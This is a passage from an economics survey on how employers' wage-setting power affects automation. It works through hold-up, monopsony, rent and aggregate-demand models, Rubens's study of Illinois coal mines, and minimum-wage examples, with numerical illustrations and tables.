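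### Hold-up: who keeps the return on a machine

A firm usually pays for a machine before it knows what wages it will pay in later years. If the machine makes the business more profitable, workers may demand a share of the gain. Suppose a machine costs $100 a day and adds $150 a day to revenue, after other costs. If the firm expects workers to win half of the $150, it won't buy the machine, because the $75 left over wouldn't cover the cost. The firm and its workers together then miss out on $50 a day. If the firm expects to keep more than two thirds of the $150, it will buy the machine.

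Rubens (2022), in *Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption*, builds this problem into a model of employer power. Decisions take place in three stages:

1. The employer chooses how much to invest in machinery and bears the cost.
2. The employer and a union of skilled workers bargain over the wage. They divide profits before the cost of the machinery, and they cannot make a binding agreement about the investment itself.
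3. The union decides how much skilled labour to supply at that wage, while the employer hires unskilled workers at a fixed market wage.

Rubens uses "employer power" to mean the employer's bargaining strength in the second stage. This differs from η, which stays constant in his model while bargaining strength changes. If the employer has all the bargaining strength, it sets the wage, as in the standard monopsony model.

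Rubens proves that, with machinery held constant, output falls as the employer's bargaining power rises, because the employer pushes down wages by employing fewer skilled workers. Rubens also proves that when the employer can choose its machinery, greater bargaining power leads it to invest more. The second result requires, among other things, that each additional unit of machinery adds less to output than the one before.

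More employer power can raise or lower output, because it encourages investment but reduces employment. Rubens simulates a technology that raises overall productivity by 20% and skilled workers' productivity by a further 5%, with an η of 4. Output is highest when the employer has about a third of the bargaining power. Up to that level, the gain from more investment exceeds the loss from reduced employment, and beyond it the loss is larger. Rubens then measures both effects in nineteenth-century Illinois coal mines.

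In another version of the model, the union and the employer bargain over employment as well as pay. They choose the employment level that is best for them jointly and argue only about how to divide the proceeds, so employer power no longer holds down hiring. Greater employer power still encourages investment, and output always rises as a result. Hold-up by itself is therefore not a reason to call the extra machines excessive.

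In Azar and colleagues' model, by contrast, a firm may spend $24 to replace a worker whose time is worth $13, because doing so lowers its other workers' pay. Both theories predict more machines where employers are more powerful, so that pattern alone doesn't show whether the machines are wasteful. A binding agreement about machinery and future wages would remove the hold-up problem but leave a wage-setting firm's high marginal cost of labour unchanged. Rubens mentions the Hollywood writers' strikes as an example of the tension between bargaining over pay and bargaining over technology.

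Hold-up is probably weaker when a firm can easily reverse its investment. A firm that rents software by the month can cancel if workers demand too much, but one that builds a custom production line may recover little of what it spent. The theory also applies to investment in general, which doesn't always mean automation. The machinery in Rubens's model, for example, makes workers more productive and need not take over anyone's tasks.

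### If the firm can hire without raising everyone's pay

Azar and colleagues assume that each firm pays all its workers the same wage. Suppose instead that the single employer in the example knows the least each worker would accept and pays exactly that. Hiring the twentieth worker then adds only $20 to the wage bill, because nobody else gets a raise. The firm hires 20 people, as a competitive market does, and buys no machines. Its profit is $400 and worker surplus is zero. Evidence that powerful employers automate no more than others would therefore not show that their power is harmless to workers.

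Real firms rarely know so much, but they may be able to pay different wages to groups they can tell apart. Suppose workers in two groups each add $30 an hour, and η is 1 for the first group and 4 for the second. Under the wage rule, the firm pays the first group $15 an hour and the second $24, but the marginal cost of labour is $30 in both. A machine that does the same work for $28 an hour therefore saves the firm $2 an hour at the margin, whichever group it replaces a worker from. The first group's low pay does not protect it from automation here, because that pay reflects the workers' weak position rather than a low marginal cost of hiring them.

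Kline shows that whether individual bargaining removes the mechanism depends on how firms bargain. In one class of models, a firm commits to a maximum wage and then bargains with each worker over pay below it. The firm chooses that maximum by the same kind of condition that sets the wage in the standard monopsony model, even though equally productive colleagues end up with different pay. Unequal pay within a firm is therefore weak evidence against the mechanism.

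Firms can also recruit by advertising. If advertising brings in one more worker for the equivalent of $2 an hour, a firm has no reason to spend $10 on raises for everyone else, so automating her job saves less. In one version of the effort model by Caldwell and colleagues, workers receive their full marginal revenue product, and more people want to work at the firm than it needs. The firm can hire the next applicant at the going wage, so the extra hiring cost is zero even though η is low. A binding minimum wage can have the same effect. A low η therefore does not by itself show that a firm has this incentive to automate.

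Replacing some workers may even make the others more expensive to employ. Valenzuela-Stookey (2025), in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, studies a firm whose workers know which tasks they dislike while the firm does not. For example, in an office where staff can trade filing for phone calls, people who hate the phone choose more filing, and others accept more calls in return for less filing. If software takes over the filing, the office can no longer match people to the work they mind least in this way, and it may have to pay more to get the calls answered.

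Valenzuela-Stookey finds that automating one task makes the others cheaper when the firm knows its workers' preferences well, but can make them more expensive when it knows little. His basic model holds wages fixed, so it does not directly contradict Azar and colleagues, but the same result can occur when several firms compete for workers. This result weakens the general claim that a firm can count on cheaper labour after it automates.

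### If machines become more expensive as firms buy more

In the worked example, machines cost $24 each however many the employer buys, and it buys 4 and keeps 12 workers. Suppose instead that many such employers buy at the same time, and the price rises by $1 for each machine that the average employer buys. Each employer then buys 1.6 machines at $25.60 and keeps 12.8 workers. If the price rises because of one firm's own orders, the firm takes this into account, as it does with wages, so it buys only one machine and keeps 13 workers. Valenzuela-Stookey's model has a rising cost of this kind, since each additional unit of computing costs at least as much as the one before.

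Employer power still increases automation in these examples, but by much less. The effect would be weakest during an investment boom, when suppliers of machines or computer chips can't keep up with demand.

Azar and colleagues assume that the economy has a fixed stock of machinery, whose rent adjusts until firms want to use all of it. Employer power then leads firms to spread this machinery over more tasks. Machines do a larger share of the tasks, but their number doesn't change, so counting robots would not reveal the increase in automation.

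### If firms also set their prices

Azar and colleagues' mechanism does not depend on their assumption that firms cannot influence the price of what they sell. In *Beyond Skills*, Mileni Munari (2025) studies firms that set both wages and prices. If automating a task cost nothing beyond the rent on the machine, these firms would again compare that rent with w(1 + 1/η).

He also adds a fixed cost for each task a firm automates, since equipment usually has to be designed for a particular plant. Setting up an industrial robot can cost up to four times as much as the robot itself. A firm that saves $1 on each unit must produce 50,000 units to recover a $50,000 installation, so larger firms automate more. The fixed cost can work against Azar and colleagues' mechanism, because an employer that holds down hiring also produces less and has fewer units to spread it over. Employer power may therefore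 reduce automation where installation is expensive and output is small.

Competition for customers also gives firms a motive to automate that is unrelated to wages. A firm that automates more than its rivals can undercut them, although *The AI Layoff Trap* notes that these gains cancel out when all firms automate equally. Researchers who compare automation across firms have to separate this motive from the effect of employer power.

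Power over product prices can also reverse the conclusion that the machines are wasteful. In the worked example, each additional unit of work adds less revenue than the one before. Suppose this is because the firm has to lower its price to sell more, and each unit of work makes one unit of the product. When the employer buys its four machines, output rises from 13.33 to 16 units and the price falls from $33.33 to $32. Customers gain about 19.56. Total surplus, including that of customers, rises from 400 to 408, though workers still lose 16.89.

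## Theory: why such an employer may automate less, and other causes of excessive automation

In Azar and colleagues' model, a wage-setting firm gains from replacing one worker partly because it can then pay the others less. If it automates everyone's work, it has no remaining wages to cut, and it also loses the profit it was making on those workers. That profit is larger where the employer has more power over wages. In Balmaceda's model, which is built around this loss, employers with more of this power automate less.

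### Giving up a profitable worker

Decisions in Balmaceda's model take place in four steps:

1. Each firm decides whether to automate a job.
2. Firms that have not automated set their wages, all at the same time.
3. Workers see the wages and learn how much they would like working at each firm. Each takes the job she prefers, or none.
4. Firms learn how skilled their recruits are and decide whether to give them generative AI to work with.

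Pay follows the wage rule, and η is higher when more firms compete for workers or when workers have better alternatives. Suppose a worker adds $30 an hour, and a machine could make the same product for $22 an hour. A firm with an η of 4 pays her $24 and makes $6 on her. It would make $8 on the machine, so it automates. A firm with an η of 2 pays her $20 and makes $10, so it keeps her. In this example, a firm automates if the machine costs less than the wage, and employer power lowers the wage. A firm with fewer rivals also gets more applicants, which makes hiring even more profitable.

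Firms need not all make the same choice. When some automate, the rest have fewer rivals for workers, which gives them more power to pay less. This makes hiring more profitable and discourages them from automating. If the machine is neither very good nor very bad, each firm in the model automates with some probability.

Balmaceda nevertheless finds too much automation. A firm keeps everything a machine produces beyond its cost, but it has to share a worker's output with her. If the worker in the example could produce and earn only $15 elsewhere, using the $22 machine wastes $7 an hour. The firm with an η of 2 avoids this waste, but it would buy an $18 machine and waste $3. With an η of 1, the wage would be $15 and the firm would buy only machines that are worth their cost. The waste comes from the worker's rent, the $9 or $5 that she earns above her alternative. Employer power reduces the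 waste by reducing this rent, so in this model less automation does not mean that workers are doing well.

Balmaceda uses two standards of efficiency, and the stricter one is hard to defend as a guide to policy. It compares a machine's output, net of its cost, with the worker's full output, as if her time had no other use. By that standard, a machine that produces the same output as a worker is wasteful if it costs anything. The other standard accounts for the worker's alternative and how much she likes the job. It also implies too much automation, but over a narrower range of machines.

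The model treats generative AI as a tool that makes workers more productive, separate from the machines that replace them. A firm buys the tool after setting the wage, so it keeps the whole gain and buys the efficient amount for the workers it has. But because firms automate too many jobs, too few workers remain to use it. The firm's efficient choice depends on this timing, because if workers could renegotiate their pay after the purchase, the firm would face the hold-up problem again.

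Workers also face a hold-up problem when they decide how much to train. Training raises their pay by less than it raises the value of what they produce, so they receive only part of the return, which weakens their incentive to train. The threat of automation can strengthen that incentive, because a more skilled worker may be too profitable to replace.

### All the workers or only some of them

A small change to the earlier example of a local market shows why Azar and colleagues disagree with Balmaceda. In the original version, the marginal revenue product was 40 − L dollars, and a single employer made a profit of $266.67 an hour without machines. The employer could mix people and machines, and it started buying machines once they cost less than $26.67.

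Suppose instead that the employer must use either workers or machines for all the work. With machines that cost c dollars each, its profit would be (40 − c)²/2, which exceeds the $266.67 it earns with workers only if c is below $16.91. Competitive firms pay workers $20 and switch to machines when machines cost less than $20, in both cases.

| Machine price below which firms start to automate | They can mix workers and machines | They must use one or the other |
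|---|---|---|
| Competitive firms | $20 | $20 |
| Single employer | $26.67 | $16.91 |

Employer power raises automation in the first column, where the employer can mix workers and machines, and lowers it in the second, where it can't. Nothing else about the market differs. An employer that can mix gives up the last worker it hired, on whom it makes no profit after counting the raises for everyone else. Without that option, it has to give up all its workers, and it makes a good profit on most of them. Balmaceda's timing doesn't cause this reversal, since the example has no sequence of steps.

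Some technologies replace part of a workforce, while others replace all of it. A chatbot that answers a third of a call centre's calls leaves it with fewer people to recruit, which fits Azar and colleagues' model. Software that lets the company close the call centre fits Balmaceda's model. High installation costs probably favour all-or-nothing automation, because a firm that has paid to redesign a plant has little reason to keep half of the old jobs. A firm that automates one occupation completely may still employ people in others, but automation lets it pay them less only if they come from the same pool of applicants as the workers it replaced.

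### Automation that targets well-paid jobs

In Balmaceda's model, firms automate the jobs on which they make little profit. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms tend to automate the jobs where pay most exceeds workers' alternatives. These claims are compatible because, among workers with the same output and the same alternatives, the better-paid ones are less profitable to employ.

The firms in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model have no power over wages, and each hires until the last worker adds as much as she is paid. Jobs that pay a rent have more applicants than places. In the earlier example, a firm saved money by replacing a worker who earned $20, and could get $15 elsewhere, with an $18 machine. It would not use the same machine to replace a similar worker whose job paid only $15. So even if inventors are equally likely to make machines for both kinds of job, firms will use them more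 in jobs that pay a rent.

This result requires that pay does not fully adjust when the machine becomes available. If the workers on $20 agreed to take $17, they would keep their jobs and the firm would save more than it could with the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo hold rents fixed, and note that some forms of bargaining would prevent the waste. The result also depends on why pay is high. If the job paid $20 because it was dangerous, the firm would have the same incentive to use the $18 machine, but using it would be efficient because it would spare someone the danger.

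### How Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the lost rents

Acemoglu and Restrepo divide American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country, and estimate what share of each group's tasks firms automated between 1980 and 2016. Because they cannot observe this directly, they first estimate how much of the fall in the labour share in each of 49 industries was associated with the spread of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They then assign the resulting loss of tasks to the groups that did each industry's routine work in 1980. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost about 15 to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

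They separate lost rents from a general fall in demand for a group's labour by comparing wage changes within the group. The lowest-paid members presumably earn no rents, so any fall in their pay reflects lower demand. A larger fall among better-paid members suggests that some lost jobs that paid rents. They find that for every additional 10 percentage points of tasks automated, wages at a group's 30th percentile fell by 15.3% relative to other groups. Average wages fell by a further 3.7%, with the largest losses between about the 70th and 95th percentiles. Lost rents therefore account for about a fifth of the total fall in average wages.

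Union decline could produce a similar pattern if it lowered pay in the best jobs of the same groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo's other method is less open to this objection. It gives each job a fixed rent and asks whether workers in exposed groups moved out of high-rent jobs. They measure the rent in four ways, and each gives an estimate of how much more the automated jobs paid than comparable work:

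| Measure of a job's rent | Estimated extra pay in automated jobs |
|---|---|
| Pay differences between industries and occupations | 39% |
| Pay lost by workers who are laid off and find new jobs | 20% |
| How rarely workers leave for another job | 28% |
| How rarely workers quit into unemployment | 45% |

The quit rates are useful because people are slow to leave a job that pays a rent, but have no such reason to stay in one that pays extra only because it is unpleasant. Adjusting the pay measures for job quality with a 1977 survey of working conditions also changed the results little. Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on 35%. Firms could still have moved well-paid work abroad or closed plants for reasons that happened to affect the same groups. The estimates control for manufacturing employment and each sector's growth, which deals with part of this problem.

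These comparisons show how some groups fared relative to others, but not how automation affected the whole economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate this with their model, in which displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks and so pass on to those groups more than half of the fall in demand. They cannot pass on their lost rents in the same way. In this calculation, automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, with lower demand accounting for 42 percentage points and lost rents for the other 10. Automation lowered the real wages of men without a college degree by an estimated 8%, compared with 2.4% if lost rents are left out. Their real wages actually fell by 6.5%.

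The estimate that lost rents cancelled 60 to 90% of the productivity gain is less secure, because it depends on two uncertain numbers: the cost saving from automation and the extra pay in the automated jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30%, which produces the 3% gain in total factor productivity. The 30% figure comes from research on industrial robots, but they also apply it to software and other machinery. If the automated jobs paid 35% extra, the economy lost 2.7% by moving people into less valuable work, which cancels 90% of the gain. If they paid 20% extra, the loss cancels 60%. If they paid 50% extra, automation would have reduced productivity by about 0.5%. The result depends just as much on the cost saving. Halving it would roughly halve the gain, making it smaller than the 2.7% loss.

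These numbers suggest that many firms automated partly to avoid paying rents. None of them measures employer power, so they are not evidence that firms with a low η automated more. Acemoglu and Restrepo leave the combined effect of automation and employer power to future research.

### Underpaid workers who earn rents

An underpaid worker can still earn a rent, and in a firm that pays everyone the same wage, most workers probably do. The wage has to attract the last person the firm hires, and her colleagues who live nearby or like the work would have accepted less.

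The two motives for wasteful automation are less likely to occur together. If people queue for a well-paid job, the firm can hire without raising wages, so it has Acemoglu and Restrepo's motive to automate but not Azar and colleagues'. If there is no queue, the firm has Azar and colleagues' motive, but the last person it hired barely prefers this job to her alternative, so replacing her destroys little rent.

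A hospital might be short of nurses but have dozens of applicants for each reception job. It would gain from automating some of the nurses' work because it could stop raising their pay, and from automating reception because it pays those workers more than they could get elsewhere. Researchers who estimate a single η for the hospital would miss this difference. They might learn more about which motive applies from the number of qualified applicants per vacancy.

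When a firm cuts its workforce slightly by lowering pay, the workers who leave are those with the least to lose, and most of the harm comes from lower pay for those who stay. But if the firm abolishes the job entirely, all the workers lose their rent (the difference between their pay and the lowest pay they would accept), including those who would have stayed for much less.

### Inequality can rise and then fall with employer power

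In *Employer Power, Labor Saving Technical Change, and Inequality* (2018), Chau and Kanbur take labour-saving technology as given and study how employer power changes its effect on wages. In their model, workers take time to find jobs, and firms pay different wages even though all firms and all workers are identical. They show that wage inequality can first rise and then fall as employers gain power.

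A likely reason is that inequality is low at both extremes. Employers with no power all pay workers the full value of what they add, and employers with complete power all pay the least that workers will accept. In between, some firms pay little and put up with high turnover, while others pay more and keep their staff. Increasing employers' power can therefore widen or narrow the pay gaps, depending on how much power they already have.

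Chau and Kanbur find a similar possible rise and fall as the technology advances. When employer power is low enough, the technology can raise both total output and wage inequality. If new firms can enter freely, it raises all wages, but higher wages rise more, so inequality still grows. Wage inequality is a poor measure of whether employer power makes automation more harmful, because it can be lower after automation in a town where one employer pays everybody badly than in a city where most people got a raise.

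### When firms lose one another's customers

Firms may also automate too much because laid-off workers buy less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, makes this argument. Suppose two firms sell to the same customers. Automating a task saves a firm $3, but the displaced worker then spends $4 less, split evenly between the two firms. A firm that automates therefore gains $1, whether or not the other does. If both automate, each saves $3 but loses $4 in sales, which leaves both $1 worse off than if neither had.

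In the general model there are N identical firms. Let s be the saving on each automated task, which is the wage minus the cost of the machine, and let d be the spending that the firms together lose. Fitting machines into the business gets harder as a firm automates more, and k measures how quickly this cost rises. A firm automates until the cost of fitting in one more machine equals its saving minus its own share of the lost sales. The fraction of tasks it automates is

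equilibrium rate = (s − d/N) / k

If the firms could agree on the rate that maximised their combined profit, they would count all the lost sales and choose

cooperative rate = (s − d) / k

Both rates must lie between 0 and 1. The difference between them is d(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero for a single seller and grows with the number of firms, N. The lost spending, d, equals the wage times the share of pay that workers spend on these firms' products times the share of lost pay that they do not recover.

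Suppose the wage is $20 and a machine costs $12, so the saving, s, is $8. Workers spend half their pay on the firms' products, and displaced workers recover 60% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, so the lost spending, d, is $4. If k is 10, the cooperative rate is 40%. With two firms, each would automate 60% of its tasks, and with ten firms, each would automate 76%.

N counts the firms competing for customers, which may be very different from the number competing for workers. The only factory in a remote town can have great power over wages while competing with hundreds of rivals for customers worldwide. In this model, employer power affects automation only through the wage. If employer power cut pay from $20 to $16, ten firms would automate about 37% of tasks instead of 76%, because each machine would save them less. The model leaves out the raises that a wage-setting firm avoids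 by hiring fewer people, so it does not test Azar and colleagues' prediction.

Better machines make excessive automation worse. If a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm also automates to win customers from its rivals, though these gains cancel out when all firms do it. Total spending still depends on workers' incomes, so the cooperative rate of automation stays the same and the actual rate rises further above it.

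### How much depends on demand and new jobs

The size of this problem depends heavily on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. If they recovered 90% instead of 60%, d would fall to $1. Ten firms would then automate 79% of tasks, compared with a cooperative rate of 70%, so the gap would be 9 percentage points instead of 36. If workers recovered all their pay, the gap would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think incomplete recovery is more likely, because workers in past mass layoffs had large and lasting earnings losses.

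Evidence on AI does not yet settle this. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, describes research in which employment of young workers fell in occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations was fairly stable or grew. Researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in Britain. These figures don't include the current earnings of the people who were not hired, which are needed to apply the model.

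The basic model also assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. In the example, the problem would vanish if owners spent half their profits on these products, since half of the $8 saving would replace the $4 that workers no longer spend. But owners' spending cannot solve the problem when d is larger than s, because even spending the whole saving would not replace the lost demand. Money paid for machines is also income for somebody, and some of it may come back as demand. A model of one industry can treat that money as lost, but this is much harder to justify for a whole economy.

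Falling prices might also limit the harm from AI layoffs. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a similar scenario of spiralling layoffs, argues that when supply grows, prices fall and people buy more. This is a good objection to the claim that automation must leave consumers with less, but a weaker one to *The AI Layoff Trap*. In that paper's model, prices do fall, but total spending depends on income, so firms sell more units for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their welfare measure leaves out part of what buyers gain. The cooperative automation rate maximises profits, and the rate that is best for society could be higher if products become much cheaper.

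Christos Makridis and Andrew Johnston found that output, employment and wages were rising in industries exposed to generative AI, according to ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation. Most of the additional revenue went to profits. Rising profits are consistent with the trap, because in the example with ten firms automation still raises a firm's profit by about 15 cents for each task it performs, though cooperation would raise it by 80 cents. Rising employment and wages are harder to reconcile with the model, which requires displaced workers to have less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* therefore describes something that could happen if AI displaced many more people, but there is little sign that it is happening yet.

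### Telling the models apart

Less automation at firms with a low η would be consistent with Balmaceda's model, but it could also occur simply because low-paid workers are cheap to keep. The models differ more clearly in their other predictions.

| Model | Source of the distortion | Effect of more employer power on automation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | Hiring one more worker means raising everyone's pay | More, unless firms already automate all they can | After a firm automates part of a job, pay grows more slowly for those still doing it |
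| Hold-up (Rubens) | Workers can claim part of the return on a machine after the firm has paid for it | More investment, which may be efficient | The effect is strongest for machines that are hard to resell, and vanishes if pay is agreed in advance |
| Balmaceda | The firm shares a worker's output with her but keeps all of a machine's | Less | Firms replace whole jobs at once, and the jobs on which they profit most last longest |
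| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Some jobs pay more than workers could get elsewhere | Not modelled, though a footnote suggests more | Among similar workers, the best-paid jobs go first, including jobs with a queue of applicants |
| Chau and Kanbur | Workers take time to find jobs | None, since the technology is given | Across markets, wage inequality rises and then falls with employer power |
| *The AI Layoff Trap* | Rivals bear most of the sales lost when workers lose pay | Less, because wages are lower | Profits fall during mass layoffs, most of all in industries with many sellers |

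## Case studies and wage shocks: coal mines, unions and minimum wages

Few datasets contain the information needed to test these models, which is data on both employers' power and their purchases of machines. Rubens assembled one for Illinois coal mines between 1884 and 1902 and used it to estimate his hold-up model. In the latest version of his study, he finds that more employer power leads mines to use more machines, although in his first drafts he found that it made the same machines less profitable.

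### Isolated towns and a new machine

A coal miner in the 1880s undercut the coal wall by hand and then blasted it with black powder. He also had to decide how thick to leave the pillars that held up the roof, since thick pillars wasted coal and thin ones could collapse. Miners made up three fifths of the workforce and earned about 16% more than the people who hauled the coal, loaded it or drove the mules.

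A machine that did the undercutting went on sale in 1882. Between 1884 and 1902, the share of Illinois mines using one rose from 1% to 9%, and these mines' share of output rose from 7% to 30%. The state's mine inspector called the machine "the natural enemy of the coal miner" because it let owners recruit people without a miner's skills.

Miners had few employers to choose from. The median mining town had 872 inhabitants, 43% of towns had only one coal firm, and three quarters had three or fewer. The next village was 6.6 miles away on average, most roads were unpaved, and the local railways carried only freight, so a miner who wanted to change employers usually had to move house. In winter, when people burned more coal, mines raised miners' pay but not other staff's. Rubens therefore assumes that employers had power over miners but had to pay everyone else a fixed market wage.

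The study's main source is the inspectors' reports, which list every bituminous coal mine in the state at two-year intervals, with its output, workforce and use of cutting machines. The reports provide 7,996 records but include only 106 machine installations.

### Estimating η and bargaining power

To estimate η, Rubens needs changes in coal demand that were unrelated to miners' preferences. When coal prices rose in Europe, demand increased more for Illinois mines that shipped coal by rail than for mines that sold only locally. From these changes, he estimates that a mine had to pay about 0.26% more to attract 1% more miners, which makes η about 3.9. An employer that set pay on its own would then have paid 79% of marginal revenue product. The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for η runs from about 2 to about 90, which barely rules out a competitive market.

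He also estimates that the machines made miners 21% more productive. A mine needs cutting and hauling in fairly fixed proportions, so when miners cut faster, it needs fewer of them per hauler. Mines with machines did employ about 16% fewer miners per unskilled worker.

Nobody recorded how much bargaining power employers and unions had, so Rubens infers it from wages. For each firm, he finds the employer's bargaining weight that would produce the wage the firm actually paid. A weight of 0 means the union has all the power, and 1 means the employer does. The average is 0.39. By his approximation, an employer with that weight paid miners about 91% of their marginal revenue product. Employers had more bargaining power where they employed a larger share of local miners and where immigrants made up a larger share of the population.

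Firms with higher bargaining weights used more cutting machines, as the hold-up model predicts. But a firm's calculated bargaining power rises with its profits per miner, and machines raise profits. The same pattern could therefore appear even if employer power had no effect on adoption.

### The strikes of 1897–98

A wave of strikes provides a better test. Miners walked out at a quarter of Illinois's coal mines, and pay later rose at 92% of those mines. Across the state, a miner's daily pay rose from about $1.80 to about $2.50. Rubens compares changes at striking mines with changes at other mines over the same period.

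| Change relative to other mines | Mines where the strike raised pay | All striking mines |
|---|---|---|
| Union bargaining power | +20% | +15% |
| Output | +41% | +33% |
| Chance of acquiring a cutting machine | −2.0 percentage points | −3.6 percentage points |

The evidence on machines is weak. The first of the two declines could easily be due to chance, and the second is only borderline significant. Both are ten times larger in Rubens's text than in his table, but the table is almost certainly right, since only 9% of mines had a machine even in 1902.

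The rise in output is a clearer sign of employer power. If a union forces up pay at a firm that had been paying the market wage, the firm should hire fewer people and produce less. These mines produced more, presumably because more people were willing to work in them at the higher wage. However, Rubens acknowledges that the strikes were not random, and miners may have been more likely to strike at mines that were already growing.

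Rubens takes the fall in machine purchases as confirmation of hold-up, meaning that owners bought fewer machines because they expected a stronger union to claim more of the return. The fall fits Azar and colleagues' model equally well. In that model, once a union has fixed a higher wage, a mine can hire another miner without raising everyone else's pay, so it has less reason to replace miners with machines. Hold-up also requires that owners can't easily recover what they spent on machines. But mines scrapped 60 of the 106 installations during the period, which Rubens takes as a sign that a second-hand market existed.

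### A simulated rise in employer power

Rubens then uses the model to simulate a 5% increase in every employer's bargaining power. The table compares the results when mines can and cannot change their use of machines.

| | Machine use fixed | Machine use can change |
|---|---|---|
| Use of cutting machines | 0% | +45% |
| Output | −16% | −14% |
| Consumer surplus | −13% | −11% |
| Worker surplus | −24% | −22% |
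| Producer surplus | +57% | +62% |
| Total surplus | −1.7% | +0.7% |

More powerful employers hold down employment and pay, and the additional machines make up for only a small part of the lost output. The 45% increase amounts to only one percentage point, with 3.1% of firms using a machine instead of 2.1%.

The small gain in total surplus is doubtful because Rubens defines producer surplus as revenue minus wages, which leaves out the fixed cost of the machines. He estimates this cost at about $9,200 in 1882, falling by roughly $930 every two years. Subtracting it would reduce the gain and might turn it into a loss.

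A better machine would help consumers much more than workers. When Rubens triples the machine's effects on productivity, the same increase in employer power lowers output by only 3% and consumer surplus by 1.5%, but workers still lose 17% of their surplus. In the standard monopsony model, consumers and workers suffer to a similar extent because output falls along with employment. With a labour-saving machine, employers can maintain output with fewer miners.

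### Why the first drafts pointed the other way

In the July 2022 draft of *Oligopsony Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, Rubens estimated that the average return on a cutting machine would have been 28% higher if each town had had ten employers instead of one. On this measure, employer power discouraged mechanisation. In his February 2022 draft, the estimated increase was 16%.

The reasoning in these drafts resembles Balmaceda's. Suppose a miner adds $2.50 a day and earns $2, while a hauler adds $1.60 and earns $1.60. The employer makes 50 cents a day on the miner and nothing on the hauler, so a machine that shifts work from miners to haulers costs it some of that profit. With more employers in town, miners' pay rises towards $2.50 and the employer has less profit to lose. A machine that increases the need for miners adds to that profit, but adds less when there are more employers.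 In the July draft, moving from one employer to ten would have lowered the return on such a machine by 6% and its use by 17%.

The effect on purchases was much less certain than the effect on returns. Going from one employer to ten raised the use of cutting machines by a statistically insignificant 9% in the July draft and barely changed it in the February draft. Rubens measures the return as a percentage of profits, but a firm deciding whether to pay a fixed cost cares about the gain in dollars. Competition for miners can raise the percentage while reducing the profits it applies to, so the dollar gain doesn't necessarily rise.

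Cutting machines reduced the need for skilled miners in every version, so a change in the technology does not explain the reversal. Rubens changed his measure of employer power from the number of employers to their bargaining power, which brought hold-up into the model. He also extended the data from 1894 to 1902 and estimated η from coal prices instead of seasonal weather. Two drafts from 2024, both titled *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, already use the new approach. In the March draft, Rubens estimates what would have happened if employers' bargaining power had stayed at its 1890 level instead of rising. In the June draft, he instead raises that power by one standard deviation.

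| Draft | Simulated change | Use of cutting machines | Output | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Ten employers per town instead of one | Almost none | – | – |
| July 2022 | Ten employers per town instead of one | +9%, not significant | – | – |
| March 2024 | Employer bargaining power stays at its 1890 level | −23% | +9.5% | +5.3% |
| June 2024 | Employer bargaining power up one standard deviation | +21% | −21% | −7.2% |
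| July 2025 | Employer bargaining power up 5% | +45% | −14% | +0.7% |

In versions of the paper since 2024, stronger employers consistently use more machines and produce less coal, but the size of the effect varies. The 5% increase in the latest version raises a typical bargaining weight only from 0.39 to about 0.41, yet it has twice the effect on machine use that a one-standard-deviation increase had in the version from a year earlier. The effect on total surplus also changed sign.

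The versions also differ on how mines set wages. The 2022 drafts state that firms set them unilaterally until 1898. The later versions assume that a union bargained throughout the period, but they also report that many miners had to sign contracts promising not to join a union, and that annual wage negotiations began only after the strikes. If the earlier account is right, hold-up by a union can't explain much of what mines did before 1898.

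Both results could be correct, because having fewer rivals for workers differs from having more bargaining power. An owner with no competing employers nearby makes a good profit on each miner and may want to keep him, while an owner facing a weak union can invest without fear of losing the return. The coal study therefore doesn't give a single answer on whether employer power speeds up automation, even for one machine in one state.

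### Universities and adjunct teachers

To avoid hiring workers whose pay it would have to raise, an employer can also hire other people instead of buying machines. Goolsbee and Syverson, who estimated η at about 5 for American academics, studied how universities choose between tenure-track professors and adjuncts, who teach on short contracts. According to Rubens's summary, universities' power over tenure-track staff leads them to employ more adjuncts instead.

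As in Azar and colleagues' model, employer power can push a firm away from hiring the group it underpays. In a hypothetical example with an η of 5, hiring one more professor at $100,000 costs the university $120,000 because it also has to raise her colleagues' pay. If the university could hire adjuncts to do the same teaching for $110,000 without raising anyone's pay, it would choose them, even though they cost more than her salary.

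The case somewhat supports the idea that employers respond to the marginal cost of labour and not only to the wage. It is weaker evidence about automation that replaces all workers at once, because a university can add adjuncts one at a time and keep its other professors.

### What a minimum wage does to the incentive

Most other evidence on labour costs and automation comes from minimum wages, which governments usually change for reasons unrelated to any one firm's plans. A higher minimum wage raises the pay of the lowest-paid workers, which can lead firms to buy more machines, but it can also lead an employer with power over wages to buy fewer.

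In the earlier example of a local market, where it took a wage of L dollars to attract L workers and a machine cost $24, the single employer hired 12 people and bought 4 machines. With a minimum wage of $16, it can hire up to 16 people at $16 each without raising anyone's pay, so it hires all 16 and buys no machines. The employer automates only if the minimum wage rises above $24, the price of a machine, and then it replaces everybody.

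| Minimum wage | Single employer: workers | Single employer: machines | Competitive firms: workers | Competitive firms: machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| $14 | 14 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| $16 | 16 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| $20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| $25 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

If Azar and colleagues are right, a moderate minimum wage should reduce automation where employers are powerful, but leave automation unchanged or increase it in a competitive market. An average across all firms mixes the two cases, so researchers need separate estimates for places with more and less employer power.

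### Minimum wages and automatable jobs

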